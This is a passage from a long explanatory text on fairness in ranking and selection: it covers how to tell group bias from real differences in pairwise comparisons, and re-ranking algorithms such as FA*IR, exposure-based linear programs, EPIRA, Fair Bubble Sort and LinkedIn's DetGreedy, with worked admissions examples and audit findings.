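The two race rows fit all 30,000 comparisons equally well. In the published estimates, all three measures understate non-white students. In the shifted estimates, non-white students are 1.35 points weaker on average and undergraduate grades favour them. The comparisons show only that undergraduate grades are about 0.8 more favourable to them than the LSAT, and about 1.1 more favourable than law grades. Ferrara and co-authors mention unequal access to education as a reason to distrust the gap. They acknowledge that discrimination in society may also have made the true scores differ, and say that the method then reduces those differences.

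Choices made by a judge known to be neutral would help separate bias from a real difference between groups. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, study language models that judge other models and may favour their own family. Take one candidate and one judge from each of two families, and suppose that both judges choose each candidate half the time. This could happen because the candidates are equal and the judges impartial, or because the first candidate is better by 1 and both judges mark it down by 1. An unbiased judge would choose the first candidate 50% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second. Adding a judge from a third family distinguishes the two cases, but only because the paper's statistical model assumes that such a judge has no family bias. A college has no obvious equivalent of this judge, since men and women may share the same prejudice against women.

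### Waiting for outcomes

If raters underrate women, the women they select should later do better than men with the same ratings. *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2021) makes this comparison for 30,000 management-track employees of a large retail chain. Somers, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, reports that women received higher performance ratings than men on average but 8.3% lower ratings for potential, and were 14% less likely to be promoted. Women later outperformed men with the same potential ratings, both on average and among those who narrowly won promotion, so the lower ratings were not accurate forecasts. Performance ratings are also judgements, but if they were biased against women, the finding would be stronger.

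Outcomes arrive late and, for the people a college rejects, never. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows how guesses about those people distort a fairness check. The measured share of suitable people that a college accepts equals the true share multiplied by

κ = (number who are truly suitable) ÷ (number whom the college believes suitable)

Suppose that 40 women and 40 men are suitable and the college admits 20 of each, so the true share admitted is 50% for both. The college correctly estimates that 20 of the men it rejected were suitable, but it recognises only 10 of the 20 suitable women it rejected. For women κ is 40 ÷ 30, so the measured share is 67%, compared with 50% for men. The college appears to favour women because it underrated the women it rejected. Admitting some applicants at random would solve this, though some of those admitted would fail.

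### Trusting a small subset

A college could have a careful panel re-judge some of the pairs and treat its verdicts as correct. If the readers' penalty on women is 1, about 16 trusted verdicts on evenly matched mixed pairs would estimate the real gap with a standard error of 0.5, and 64 would reduce it to 0.25. So few are needed because the panel has to measure only the gap between the groups, while the ordinary comparisons supply the order within them. But if the panel shares the readers' prejudice, the college will mistake that prejudice for a real difference.

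Xu and colleagues use trusted verdicts to decide whether to apply their correction. They apply it only if the corrected ranking agrees with a few trusted verdicts at least as well as the naive ranking does. In 6,000 decisions for each number of trusted verdicts, this rule wrongly applied the correction twice with 5 verdicts and never with 10 or more. It also often left the correction off when it would have helped, applying it in only 22% of those cases with 5 verdicts and 59% with 40. Forty verdicts from a stronger model cost about 14 cents, ten times as much as the cheap judge's own comparisons, though one decision can apply to many similar sets of answers.

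Without trusted labels, auditors sometimes look for places where a model's predictions disagree with the recorded labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) finds that these checks become less sensitive if the model learns the systematic error in the labels or if the groups already differ, so it treats the results as signs of possible bias, not as estimates of its size. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that fairness papers often mention possible label bias but rarely measure it.

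### Showing the same candidate under different labels

The college could also send d's file to some readers under a woman's name and to others under a man's name, and have each reader compare it with b's. The file's quality is the same either way, so the difference in log-odds between the two results is the readers' bias. If d wins 50% of the time as a man and 27% as a woman, the penalty is 1. With 100 comparisons under each name, the standard error is about 0.3.

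Xu and colleagues tried the equivalent on their language-model judges. They wrote a terse and an elaborate version of each answer with the same facts, and the model gave both versions the same quality. When a judge compares the two versions, the quality cancels, leaving only the elaboration bias and the position term. They repeated their test of how much the fit worsens as the bias moves away from its best-fitting value.

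| Different answers in the set | 8 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in log-likelihood, each version with its own quality | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Change in log-likelihood, both versions sharing one quality | 10.8 | 30.8 | 75.3 | 172.7 |

Both rows come from the same verdicts and differ only in whether the analyst knows which versions belong together. Xu and colleagues point out that statisticians have long used repeated measurements of the same unit to remove its fixed effect. Position bias in clicks can be handled in a similar way. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) shows that a common type of click model can separate position from relevance if the same documents appear in different positions and these shared documents link all the positions.

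When the candidates are people, a reader who sees the same file twice under different names will notice, so the two versions must go to different readers, and the test then measures their average bias instead of each reader's. Other details in the file may reveal the applicant's sex. The test also measures only how readers react to the name. If the marks in a file are too low because of a biased exam or a worse school, they are too low under either name.

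### Trusting the data is also an assumption

Assuming that groups are equal may be wrong, for example because one had better schools. *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* argues that it may be more ethical to share help such as jobs and loans equally when there is no reason to think one group more deserving, but that it may be appropriate to penalise groups at different rates when there is evidence that they offend at different rates. However, a difference in recorded offences may also reflect bias, as the COMPAS arrest data showed.

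The usual reply is that leaving the ranking uncorrected also requires an assumption. An uncorrected ranking sets θ to zero, but the likelihood is the same at every value of θ. Friedler and colleagues state "what you see is what you get" as an axiom. True merit usually can't be measured, as *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) points out, so neither that axiom nor "we're all equal" can be checked directly.

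Neither side can rely on the comparisons alone, but that does not make the two assumptions equally plausible. Outcomes like those at the retail chain, or a trial with changed names, can make one much more credible in a particular case. A college can also consider a bias that explains only part of the gap. If the exam understates all the women's totals by the same amount, the officer can work out how large the understatement must be to change a decision. An understatement of up to 1 point leaves the order of the eight applicants unchanged. Between 1 and 2 points, d moves above c, but the same four people get interviews. Above 2 points, f replaces e on the shortlist, and above 5 points, k also replaces c.

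## How post-processing re-ranks a finished list

A college that has decided what share of places or attention women should get can apply it by re-ranking the finished list, without changing the marks or retraining a model. Several algorithms do this, and they differ in the rule they enforce, how they choose among the lists that satisfy it, and what information they need about the candidates.

### FA\*IR: one queue for each group

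The FA\*IR algorithm by Zehlike and colleagues builds a list that passes the FA\*IR binomial test at every place. Its inputs are the length k of the list, a score and a group label for each candidate, the target share p, and the significance level for each test, already lowered to allow for the number of tests.

1. Put the protected candidates in one queue and everyone else in another, each sorted by score.
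2. Use the binomial test to work out how many protected candidates the first i places need, for every i up to k.
3. Fill the list from the top. If it has fewer protected candidates than the next place requires, take the head of the protected queue. Otherwise compare the heads of the two queues and take the higher score, with ties going to the protected candidate.

The officer's score order already passes with a target of 0.5 or 0.6 for women, but a target of 0.7, tested at a significance level of 0.1 for each place, changes the order.

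| Place | Women needed so far | Women already placed | Head of women's queue | Head of men's queue | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | d (11) | b (14) | b, higher score |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | d (11) | c (12) | d, required |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | f (8) | c (12) | c, higher score |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | f (8) | e (10) | f, required |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | k (7) | e (10) | e, higher score |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | k (7) | l (6) | k, required |
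| 7 | 3 | 3 | o (4) | l (6) | l, higher score |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | o (4) | none left | o |

The result is the alternating order b, d, c, f, e, k, l, o, but the correction for multiple tests undoes it. A list generated by coin tosses with a 70% chance of a woman would fail these minimums 16% of the time. Lowering the significance level of each test to 0.08 reduces that to 9.6% and changes the minimums to 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4. The score order meets these exactly, so FA\*IR leaves it unchanged and e keeps the interview. In such a short list, whether f gets an interview depends on a statistical setting that few admissions officers would recognise as a policy decision.

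The pool of candidates must also be large enough. At a target proportion of 0.8 and the uncorrected significance level, the first eight places need five women, but only four applied. Zehlike and colleagues guarantee that the list satisfies the rule if each group has at least k candidates. With fewer, the list will satisfy the rule at the top but may break it further down.

Zehlike and colleagues measure a candidate's loss as the gap between their score and the lowest score ranked above them. In the new order, e has 10 points and ranks below f, who has 8, so e's loss is 2, the largest in the list. They prove that, among all lists that pass the test and keep each group in score order, FA\*IR first minimizes the largest loss among excluded candidates and then the largest loss within the list. Once each group's order is fixed, the number of women in the top k determines which women they are,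 and FA\*IR never puts a woman above a man with a higher score unless the minimum requires it.

The 2017 paper compared FA\*IR with a method by Feldman and colleagues, which gives each protected candidate the score of the person at the same relative position in the other group. The table shows four of the tests, and its last two columns give how many places the worst-treated candidate lost under each method.

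| Candidates and protected group | Share of pool | Share of top k by score | Share with FA\*IR (target) | Share with Feldman's method | Places lost, FA\*IR | Places lost, Feldman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants least likely to reoffend, top 1,000: African-Americans | 51% | 25% | 46% (0.5) | 51% | 319 | 393 |
| German credit applicants, top 100: under 25 | 15% | 9% | 15% (0.2) | 15% | 7 | 8 |
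| German credit applicants, top 100: under 35 | 55% | 24% | 50% (0.6) | 55% | 30 | 36 |
| SAT takers, top 1,500: women | 53% | 49% | 57% (0.6) | 56% | 365 | 241 |

FA\*IR reduced ranking quality, measured by NDCG, by at most 1.4%. Zehlike and colleagues stress that this was usually a smaller loss than with Feldman's method. But in the first and third rows FA\*IR also gave the protected group fewer places, because its binomial test allows a shortfall that could be due to chance. The second row is the fairest comparison, since both methods gave the protected group 15% of the places. There the worst-treated person lost 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 with FA\*IR and 0.17 with Feldman's method. All these losses are relative to the original scores, which for the defendants came from the disputed COMPAS tool.

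FA\*IR uses the scores only to see which of two candidates ranks higher. If the officer replaced the eight sums with the numbers 8 down to 1, every choice in the table would be the same. FA\*IR can therefore re-rank a finished list even if nobody knows the scores behind it.

### A linear program for attention

Singh and Joachims regulate attention, and their method produces a lottery. Eight applicants have 40,320 possible orders, far more than anyone wants to compare one by one. The method instead works with a table P of only 64 numbers, in which P(i, j) is the probability that candidate i holds place j. With u(i) for the relevance of candidate i and v(j) for the attention that place j gets, the task is to

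maximise the sum, over all i and j, of u(i) × P(i, j) × v(j)

subject to three conditions. Each candidate's probabilities add up to 1, each place's probabilities add up to 1, and the two groups' average exposures are equal. All of these are linear in P, so this is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly.

In a list of only b (14 points), c (12) and d (11), the three places have the usual attention weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5. Equal exposure requires d, the only woman, to get a third of the total attention, or 0.71. Second place gives only 0.63, so she must sometimes come first. The best table is this one.

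| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Expected exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b (man) | 0.785 | 0.215 | 0 | 0.92 |
| c (man) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| d (woman) | 0.215 | 0.785 | 0 | 0.71 |

The men average 0.71 too. The score-weighted total drops from 27.1 to 26.7, or 1.4%.

Readers need an actual list, so the last step splits the table into rankings. The algorithm finds an order whose three cells are all above zero, here b, d, c, and gives it a probability equal to its smallest cell, 0.785. It then subtracts that amount from the three cells and repeats with what is left, which gives d, b, c a probability of 0.215. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that such a split exists, and it never needs more than (n − 1)² + 1 rankings, or 50 for eight candidates. The split may not be unique. For example, a table with one third in every cell could come from using three rotations of the same order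 equally often or all six orders equally often.

Neither list is fair by itself. When b comes first, the woman gets an exposure of 0.63 and the men average 0.75. When she comes first, she gets 1 and they average 0.57. Singh and Joachims' method guarantees equal exposure only on average over many draws. In their job-seeker example, the equal-exposure table also split into two rankings. With 25 news articles from two sources, the solution was almost a fixed order except at the top, where the second source's first article moved from fifth place to first or second.

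How much the method relies on scores depends on the fairness rule. Under equal exposure, each group's total attention is fixed in advance. Adding 3 points to every woman's score then adds the same amount to the objective for every allowed table, so the best table stays the same. In the small example, d's score could be 1 or 100 and the result would not change. What matters is how scores differ within each group, which makes this version insensitive to a bias that understates all women equally. (A bias that compresses one group's scores can still change the result.)

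If each group's exposure must instead be proportional to its average score, the rule depends on how high the women's scores are. In the example, d's share falls to 0.634, and the lottery picks the order b, d, c 99.3% of the time. Understating her marks would directly lower her share. This rule can also be impossible to satisfy. With four men and four women, the most unequal order gives one group 1.84 times the attention of the other, so no ranking can satisfy the rule if the average scores differ by more than that factor. Singh and Joachims suggest adding candidates from neither group, which widens the range of possible ratios.

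### EPIRA: swaps until the gap is small enough

A platform that wants one fixed list instead of a lottery can accept a small gap in exposure between groups. Cachel and Rundensteiner (2023), in *Fairer Together*, measure this gap as the ratio of the least-exposed group's average attention to the most-exposed group's, and let the user set a minimum ratio. They compare this to the four-fifths rule for selection rates. Their method, EPIRA, uses group labels to swap candidates in a finished ranking until the ratio reaches the minimum. They designed it for a consensus ranking that combines several people's lists, and it works with any voting rule. They prove that it represents the voters' preferences between members of the same group as fully as the exposure requirement allows.

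EPIK, a slower companion method, solves exactly for the ranking that agrees with as many of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible while meeting the minimum ratio. It uses a yes-or-no variable for each pair of candidates to record which one ranks higher. Exposure depends on a candidate's position, which EPIK calculates as the number of candidates minus the number of pairs that the candidate wins. With eight candidates, for example, one who wins seven pairs comes first.

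Suppose the officer's score order is the only ballot and the minimum exposure ratio is 0.8. The score order has a ratio of 0.65. Moving d above c raises it to 0.75, and moving her above b as well raises it to 0.92. No other list reaches 0.8 with so few reversed pairs, so the optimum is d, b, c, e, f, k, l, o. This list still has only one woman among the four interviewees. The alternating order gives women two interviews, but its ratio of 0.78 is below the minimum. A college that cares about interviews should therefore count interview places and not rely on the exposure ratio alone.

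### The closest fair ranking

The last example is a case of a general problem, which is to find the list that obeys a given fairness rule and differs least from the original. The answer depends on the measure of difference. Kendall's distance counts the pairs that change order. Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each candidate moves. The alternating order has a Kendall distance of 2 and a footrule distance of 4 from the score order.

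*Fair Bubble Sort* (Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues, 2026) re-ranks lists for fairness on attributes such as age or income, which other methods must split into groups at an arbitrary threshold. It defines a list as fair when position and attribute are uncorrelated. For age, this means that in pairs of people of different ages, the older person ranks above the younger as often as below. With only two groups, this is pairwise parity. The algorithm swaps neighbours whose order adds to the imbalance, one pair at a time, until the imbalance is small enough.

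Among the eight applicants, the man ranks above the woman in 12 of the 16 mixed pairs. Swapping a man with the woman directly below him reverses exactly one pair, so four such swaps produce an even split of 8 to 8. No list can reach parity with a smaller Kendall distance, and any four such swaps are equally good. The lists d, b, c, f, k, e, l, o and b, c, d, f, k, o, e, l are therefore both optimal, although d is first in one and third in the other. The plain version of the algorithm needs no scores and has no criterion for choosing between them.

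A second version weights each reversed pair by the difference in scores and always makes the swap that adds the least to the weighted total. The two lists above then total 9 and 13 points, and the algorithm finds a list that totals 8, the minimum here. In other cases it may miss the minimum. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the total is at most about 1.21 times the minimum in one special case with long lists, and their experiments suggest that it never exceeds twice the minimum.

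Real lists often contain ties, as when an officer can't rank one file above another. Breaking ties arbitrarily may favour one group. *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* keeps the ties and looks for the list with pairwise parity that is closest to the original. In measuring closeness, it counts a pair as changed if the pair is tied in one list and ordered in the other. It offers an exact algorithm and a faster approximate one.

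### Combining several rankings

If three readers each rank all of a college's applicants, the college needs one list that is fair and close to all three rankings. *Rank aggregation algorithms for fair consensus* (2020) started this line of work with two exact methods and a third, Fair-Post, which corrects any unfair consensus ranking.

A simple way to combine readers' lists is to replace each one with its closest fair ranking, then choose the repaired list with the smallest total distance to the originals. Suppose there are n readers and the best possible fair list has total distance T. At least one reader's list is within T/n of that best list, and its repaired version is within T/n of the reader's list because it is the closest fair one. The repaired version is therefore within 2T/n of the best list, so its total distance, and that of the chosen list, is at most 3T. Repairing a good unfair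 consensus also comes within a factor of three.

*Fairness in Aggregation* (Chakraborty, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2026) improves on this for the footrule. Its rule limits how few and how many candidates from each group can be in the first k places. If the college needs only those k places, the paper's algorithm quickly finds the exact best fair list. For each candidate and each place, it first adds up how far that place is from where each reader put the candidate. Suppose three readers rank four candidates as b, c, d, f; c, b, d, f; and b, d, c, f. The college wants to fill two places, with at least one woman, and treats everyone else as being in third place.

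| | Cost in place 1 | Cost in place 2 | Cost if left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| c | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| d | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| f | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Without the rule, the best choice is b, c, at a total cost of 1 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 7. With it, the best choice is b, d, at 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 9. For larger problems, the algorithm solves a linear program much like Singh and Joachims's. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that when the rule limits the number of candidates from each group, this program has a best solution made entirely of zeros and ones, so it produces a single list without a lottery. Exposure rules don't guarantee such a solution, which is why d had to share first place with b in the three-candidate example.

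For a full ranking of all candidates, they guarantee a total distance at most twice the smallest possible, improving on the previous guarantee of three times. In their experiments, the results were nearly optimal. If the college measures distance by counting reversed pairs, the guarantee weakens to a factor of four, and a 2025 algorithm already achieves a factor of two.

### Why re-ranking is portable

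None of these algorithms uses information about how the list was produced, which is the basis for applying them in different settings. The argument for doing so has four premises, and some methods require a fifth.

1. The output is an ordered list.
2. Every candidate has a group label.
3. Someone has chosen the target shares.
4. The order within each group is trustworthy.
5. For some methods only, scores are comparable across groups.

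If its assumptions hold, the algorithm can run and its output will satisfy the rule. The methods differ mainly in what input they need besides a ranking and the labels.

| Method | What the user sets | Use of scores | Does it need premise 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FA\*IR | Target share and significance level | Only their order | No, but the original order fills places that the minimum leaves free |
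| Linear program, equal exposure | Attention weights | Differences within each group | Not for the groups' levels |
| Linear program, exposure in proportion to merit | Attention weights | In the rule itself | Yes, and the scale needs a meaningful zero |
| EPIRA | Minimum exposure ratio | None | No |
| Fair Bubble Sort, plain | Permitted imbalance | Only their order | No |
| Fair Bubble Sort, weighted | Permitted imbalance | Gaps between candidates | Yes |

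The next table shows which setting supplies each premise.

| Premise | Scores given | Learned ranker | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered list | Yes, by sorting | Yes, by sorting predictions | Yes, if a chain of comparisons links all candidates |
| Group labels | Only if someone records them separately | The same, and platforms often lack them | The same |
| Target shares | From law or policy | From law or policy | From law or policy |
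| Trustworthy order within groups | If errors affect all members equally | If the features and labels are as informative about each group | If each member has enough comparisons and the judges' bias is the same towards all members |
| Comparable scores | Only if the measurement is unbiased | Only if the training labels are unbiased, and some losses leave the zero arbitrary | Only if the judges are unbiased, and the zero is arbitrary |

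The data don't determine the target shares in any setting, so a college has to choose them for other reasons. FA\*IR takes the target share as an input, and Zehlike and colleagues expect the user to know already that the original outcome was based on inappropriate grounds.

Premise 4 matters most. If the women's scores were in the reverse order of their merit, FA\*IR with the same minimums would return b, o, c, k, e, f, l, d, the list that passed the prefix rule but failed every error measure. No algorithm in the table can detect this, since each one treats the order it receives within each group as correct.

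The re-ranker also has to receive enough of the candidate pool. If the ranker passes on only its top ten, the re-ranker can't promote a woman ranked 11th.

### Does re-ranking apply to learned rankers?

*Mitigating Matching Biases Through Score Calibration* (Moslemi, 2024) studies record matching, which means deciding whether two database entries describe the same thing. Its review of related work says that post-processing generally does not apply to supervised ranking, another name for learning to rank, because supervised ranking picks the top k directly without using scores.

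Most learned rankers produce scores. ListNet, DELTR and the Google recommender score each candidate and then sort. The survey by Zehlike and colleagues uses a separate symbol for the scores a learned ranker predicts. The re-ranking methods were also designed with learned models in mind. In the FA\*IR paper, a candidate's quality may come from a machine learning model, and Singh and Joachims expect users to plug in a model's estimates of relevance.

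Post-processing doesn't always need scores. If a model returned only an order, the officer could still run FA\*IR, EPIRA or the plain Fair Bubble Sort on it. The objection does apply to methods that need the score values, such as exposure in proportion to merit, and to models that return an unordered set, because FA\*IR would then have no order for its queues.

Moslemi's own method is another counterexample. It shifts the scores of trained neural networks until the two groups' score distributions match, without access to the networks or their training data. The method post-processes a supervised model's output, and it worked well. On a set of Amazon and Google product records, the average gap between the groups in the share of pairs accepted as matches fell from 8.9% to 0.09% for one network. Across four networks tested for accuracy on these records, the AUC fell by at most about one percentage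 point.

### What each approach can promise

A re-ranker checks its rule against the actual list, so it can guarantee results that training can't. FA\*IR meets its minimum in every list with enough protected candidates, and EPIRA keeps the exposure ratio above the chosen level. The linear program guarantees exact equality, but only on average over the rankings it draws. For a penalty added during training, Konstantinov and Lampert's bound is loose and covers only the average over future lists. Newer training methods, such as the one in *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), focus on the top of the list, but they still fix the model's weights before the applicants to be ranked are known.

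Methods that adjust the list itself have the advantage. Moslemi's calibration adjusts scores using a sample, so its results depend on the quality of that sample. On a set of iTunes and Amazon music records, using the pairs to be matched as the sample cut the gap for the network above from 13.8% to 0.65%. Using the training pairs instead left that gap at 13.8% and widened a second network's gap from 10.8% to 13.9%.

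A re-ranker's guarantee applies only to recorded group labels, so mislabelled candidates count towards the wrong group. The re-ranker also needs those labels when it ranks candidates, whereas a model can use them in training and then rank without them.

Training can improve the order within a group, but re-ranking can't. A college with trustworthy labels can train the model to get the order within each group right, then re-rank its output to secure each group's share.

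## Post-processing moved from one setting to another

Researchers have applied re-ranking to a learned ranker that recruiters use every day and to rankings recovered from pairwise comparisons. In both settings, the re-ranked lists mostly satisfied the algorithms' rules. Whether they also came closer to the true order depends on assumptions that often fail in practice.

### A learned ranker: LinkedIn Talent Search

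LinkedIn sells recruiters a search tool that retrieves members who match criteria such as job title and skills, then uses learned models to score them by how likely a successful hire is. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes the re-ranking step that LinkedIn added after these models.

LinkedIn takes the target shares from the members who match the search. If 40% of them are women, women should hold about 40% of every prefix. Geyik and colleagues compare this to equal opportunity, because it treats everyone who meets the criteria as qualified. But the target will be too low if women list a skill on their profiles less often than equally skilled men.

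The algorithm, DetGreedy, fills the list from the top. Among the first k places, a group with target share p must have at least p × k members, rounded down, and at most p × k, rounded up. If a group is about to miss its minimum, DetGreedy takes that group's best remaining candidate. Otherwise it takes the best candidate from any group below its maximum. With half the places for women, the eight applicants again come out in alternating order. FA\*IR with its corrected test did not change the score order at targets of 0.5 and even 0.7, because it allows shortfalls that could be due to chance. Geyik and colleagues preferred a rule without a significance test because it is simpler to explain and recruiters then see the same gender mix in the top results as in the whole pool.

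With four or more groups, DetGreedy can fail to give every group its minimum. Suppose four groups should hold 51%, 20.4%, 14.3% and 14.3% of the places, and the two larger groups have all the highest scores. DetGreedy can fill the first six places from those two groups without breaking any limit. At the seventh place, both smaller groups are due their first member, and only one can have it. Geyik and colleagues prove that this never happens with three groups or fewer, which was enough for gender. They also give DetConstSort, an algorithm that can revise its earlier placements, and prove that it always meets the minimums.

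LinkedIn chose post-processing partly because it works with any model, and LinkedIn's models and features change over time. The other reason is that LinkedIn filters the list after scoring, for instance to remove people who already work at the recruiter's company, so a list that was balanced before filtering may not be balanced when the recruiter sees it.

In 2018 LinkedIn showed re-ranked results to a random half of its recruiters, who numbered in the hundreds of thousands, for three weeks.

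| | Sorted by score | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches in which every prefix met the minimums | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew of the worse-off gender in the first 100 places | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages that recruiters sent to candidates | baseline | within 1%, no significant change |
| Messages that candidates answered positively | baseline | within 1%, no significant change |

Skew is the natural logarithm of a group's share of the places divided by its target share. A skew of −0.259 means the worse-off gender had about 77% of its target share, and −0.011 means about 99%. LinkedIn then deployed the method to all recruiters worldwide.

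The first two rows compare the re-ranker with its own rule, so they show that it worked as designed in a very large live system. The other two are good evidence that recruiters were no worse off. But Geyik and colleagues do not split the messages by gender, so the experiment does not show whether women heard from more recruiters or got more jobs.

### What outsiders found later

*An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2026) seems to be the first independent audit of the tool. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers ran 78 searches through a cheaper version of the product, without LinkedIn's knowledge, and collected data on about 26,000 candidates. They inferred gender from first names, and the inferred genders matched their hand labels in 95% of 5,700 cases.

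In nearly every job-specific search, women's share of the first 25 places was smaller than their share of all the candidates returned. The gap had almost vanished by about place 75. For the 12 searches with nearly complete lists, the average skew of the worse-off gender was significantly below LinkedIn's −0.011 at the end of each of the first four pages. When the researchers repeated a search on later days, women were also about 7 percentage points more likely than men to have dropped out of the top 25 or top 50.

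Behzad and colleagues take the shrinking gap as a sign that LinkedIn still re-ranks by gender. This is weak evidence, because a group's share of a prefix always approaches its share of the whole list as the prefix grows, and several of the lists had fewer than 200 people. The gap at the top is also not clear proof that the re-ranker has stopped working. DetGreedy rounds its minimums down, so when men score higher, its list can be almost one woman short of the target at any position. With a target of 30%, the first three places need not include a woman, and the first 25 need only seven, which is a skew of −0.07. Behzad and colleagues still found women underrepresented after subtracting the skew that no list could avoid, but a list with the share closest to the target can have one more woman than DetGreedy requires.

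LinkedIn's public description of this re-ranker dates from 2019, and the product has kept changing. Hutchinson (2026), in *LinkedIn updates its AI-powered hiring bot*, reports that LinkedIn launched a second version of its recruiting assistant in September 2026, with more personalised matching of candidates. The audit's figures may not describe what recruiters see in the new version. More exposure also isn't always welcome. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023) notes that, in a feature that recommends members' profiles to other members, being recommended too often can bring someone spam and unwanted connection requests.

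### Rankings recovered from comparisons

Ahnert and colleagues tested whether FA\*IR and EPIRA, which swaps candidates until the groups' exposure is nearly equal, also work on a ranking recovered from pairwise comparisons. Their simulation has 400 people, split equally into a privileged and an unprivileged group. Everyone's skill comes from the same normal distribution, but judges see members of the unprivileged group as less skilled than they are. The bias is set so that a member of the privileged group is expected to win 75% of comparisons with a member of the other group. The stronger of two people also wins 75% of the time.

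In each of 500 rounds, the simulation selects 80 people, pairs them at random and draws the winners from the Bradley–Terry model. That makes 20,000 comparisons, or 100 per person on average. Ahnert and colleagues ran everything ten times with each of three ways of selecting people:

- at random;
- with three times as many people from the unprivileged group as from the other;
- by previous success, so that people near the top of the current ranking are much more likely to compete again.

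They recovered rankings with David's Score, Rank Centrality and GNNRank, which don't use group labels, and then re-ranked the results. For comparison, they used Fairness-Aware PageRank, which builds equal group shares into the recovery itself.

| Method | Gap in exposure between groups | Overall error | Gap in error between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| FA\*IR after recovery | Largely removed, without overshooting | Much lower, and lowest of all after GNNRank | Not reduced, and tends to grow |
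| EPIRA after recovery | Largely removed | No improvement | No improvement |
| Fairness-Aware PageRank | Removed, with a slight overshoot in favour of the unprivileged group | Lower than any other method without re-ranking | Small, even when successful people compete more often |

FA\*IR lowers the overall error in this simulation because the two groups are equally skilled, so most of the bias is in how they are merged. Spreading the unprivileged group evenly through the list undoes much of it. Ahnert and colleagues got the best results with a target somewhat above one half, probably because the test allows for chance shortfalls, as it did when it left the applicants' order unchanged. With a target of one half, a list of 100 passes the corrected test with 40 protected candidates.

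FA\*IR can't reduce the error gap because it keeps the order within each group. Under selection by success, the unprivileged group gets fewer comparisons, so its internal order is already less accurate. The gap can also grow, because the error measure is the square root of a sum in which mistakes between the groups count equally for both. Suppose those mistakes contribute 0.21 to each group's sum, and mistakes within groups add 0.04 for the unprivileged group and 0.02 for the privileged group. The errors are then 0.50 and 0.48, a gap of 0.02. If re-ranking cuts the shared part to 0.05 and leaves the rest unchanged, the errors fall to 0.30 and 0.265, and the gap widens to about 0.035.

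EPIRA barely affects the error because it reaches its exposure target with very few changes. With 400 people, moving one person from place 200 to first place raises their group's total exposure by about 3%. A few such moves can close the exposure gap while hundreds of people further down stay where the biased comparisons put them.

Ahnert and colleagues also warn against relying on extra comparisons for the unprivileged group. With David's Score or Rank Centrality, the extra comparisons improved the group's exposure for a time, but the effect faded as comparisons accumulated. Rank Centrality had simply pushed the group's members to both ends of the list.

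### The same methods on human judgements

Ahnert and colleagues also tested the methods on the photographs in which online workers had judged which of two people was older. After correcting many wrong labels, they had 6,123 usable pictures, in which the women were younger on average than the men. Equal group shares would have pushed women above men who were older. They therefore made the equal-groups assumption true in this test by keeping the same number of men and women at each age, which left 4,806 pictures, 2,403 of each sex.

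The three methods that ignore group labels placed too many men near the top and ranked women less accurately. Fairness-Aware PageRank again overshot slightly, but this time its overall error was higher than theirs. Ahnert and colleagues attribute this to the weaker bias, since workers judged the man to be older in 62.7% of cases, compared with 75% in the simulation. When there is less bias to correct, the method's other weaknesses show, because its designers built it for web links, not comparisons. The workers had also compared each pair only once, which removed GNNRank's advantage. The paper is inconsistent about whether extra comparisons of women improved their exposure, reporting no improvement in the text but an improvement in a figure caption.

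EPIRA made little difference on the photographs. FA\*IR could not run, because the published Python code supports at most 400 candidates and crashed on the longer list. This is a limit of the software, since Zehlike and colleagues had worked out thresholds for lists of 1,500. So GNNRank followed by FA\*IR, the most accurate combination in the simulation, has not been tested on these human comparisons. The evidence that FA\*IR improves accuracy in this setting comes entirely from simulated people in groups that were equal by design.

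### Unequal uncertainty

A group's internal order is also less reliable when there is less information about its members. Suppose men and women are equally able, and a college admits the top tenth of each group according to a recovered ranking. Readers have compared the men often and the women rarely, so the correlation between estimated and true merit is 0.9 for men and 0.6 for women. If merit is normally distributed, about 69% of the men who truly belong in their group's top tenth get in, but only 39% of the women who do.

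Both groups get exactly their share of places, so a check of group shares would not reveal a problem. The admitted women are also weaker on average than the admitted men, which an observer might mistake for evidence that the target was too generous.

### Wrong or missing group labels

Suppose the college runs DetGreedy with half the places for women, but software that guesses sex from names labels c, a man, as a woman. The algorithm places b first and then c, because the rule now requires a woman. It puts d third because d scores higher than e, and e fourth because the rule now requires a man. According to the recorded labels, two of the four are women, as intended. But the one wrong label in eight has cancelled the correction, and the interviews go to b, c, d and e, as they would have without re-ranking.

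Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, studied this problem with LinkedIn's DetConstSort. They ranked 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 horse riders, using self-reported gender and the race that crowd workers perceived in photographs. They then replaced these labels with ones that programs guessed from names or faces, re-ranked the lists, and measured the new rankings against the original labels.

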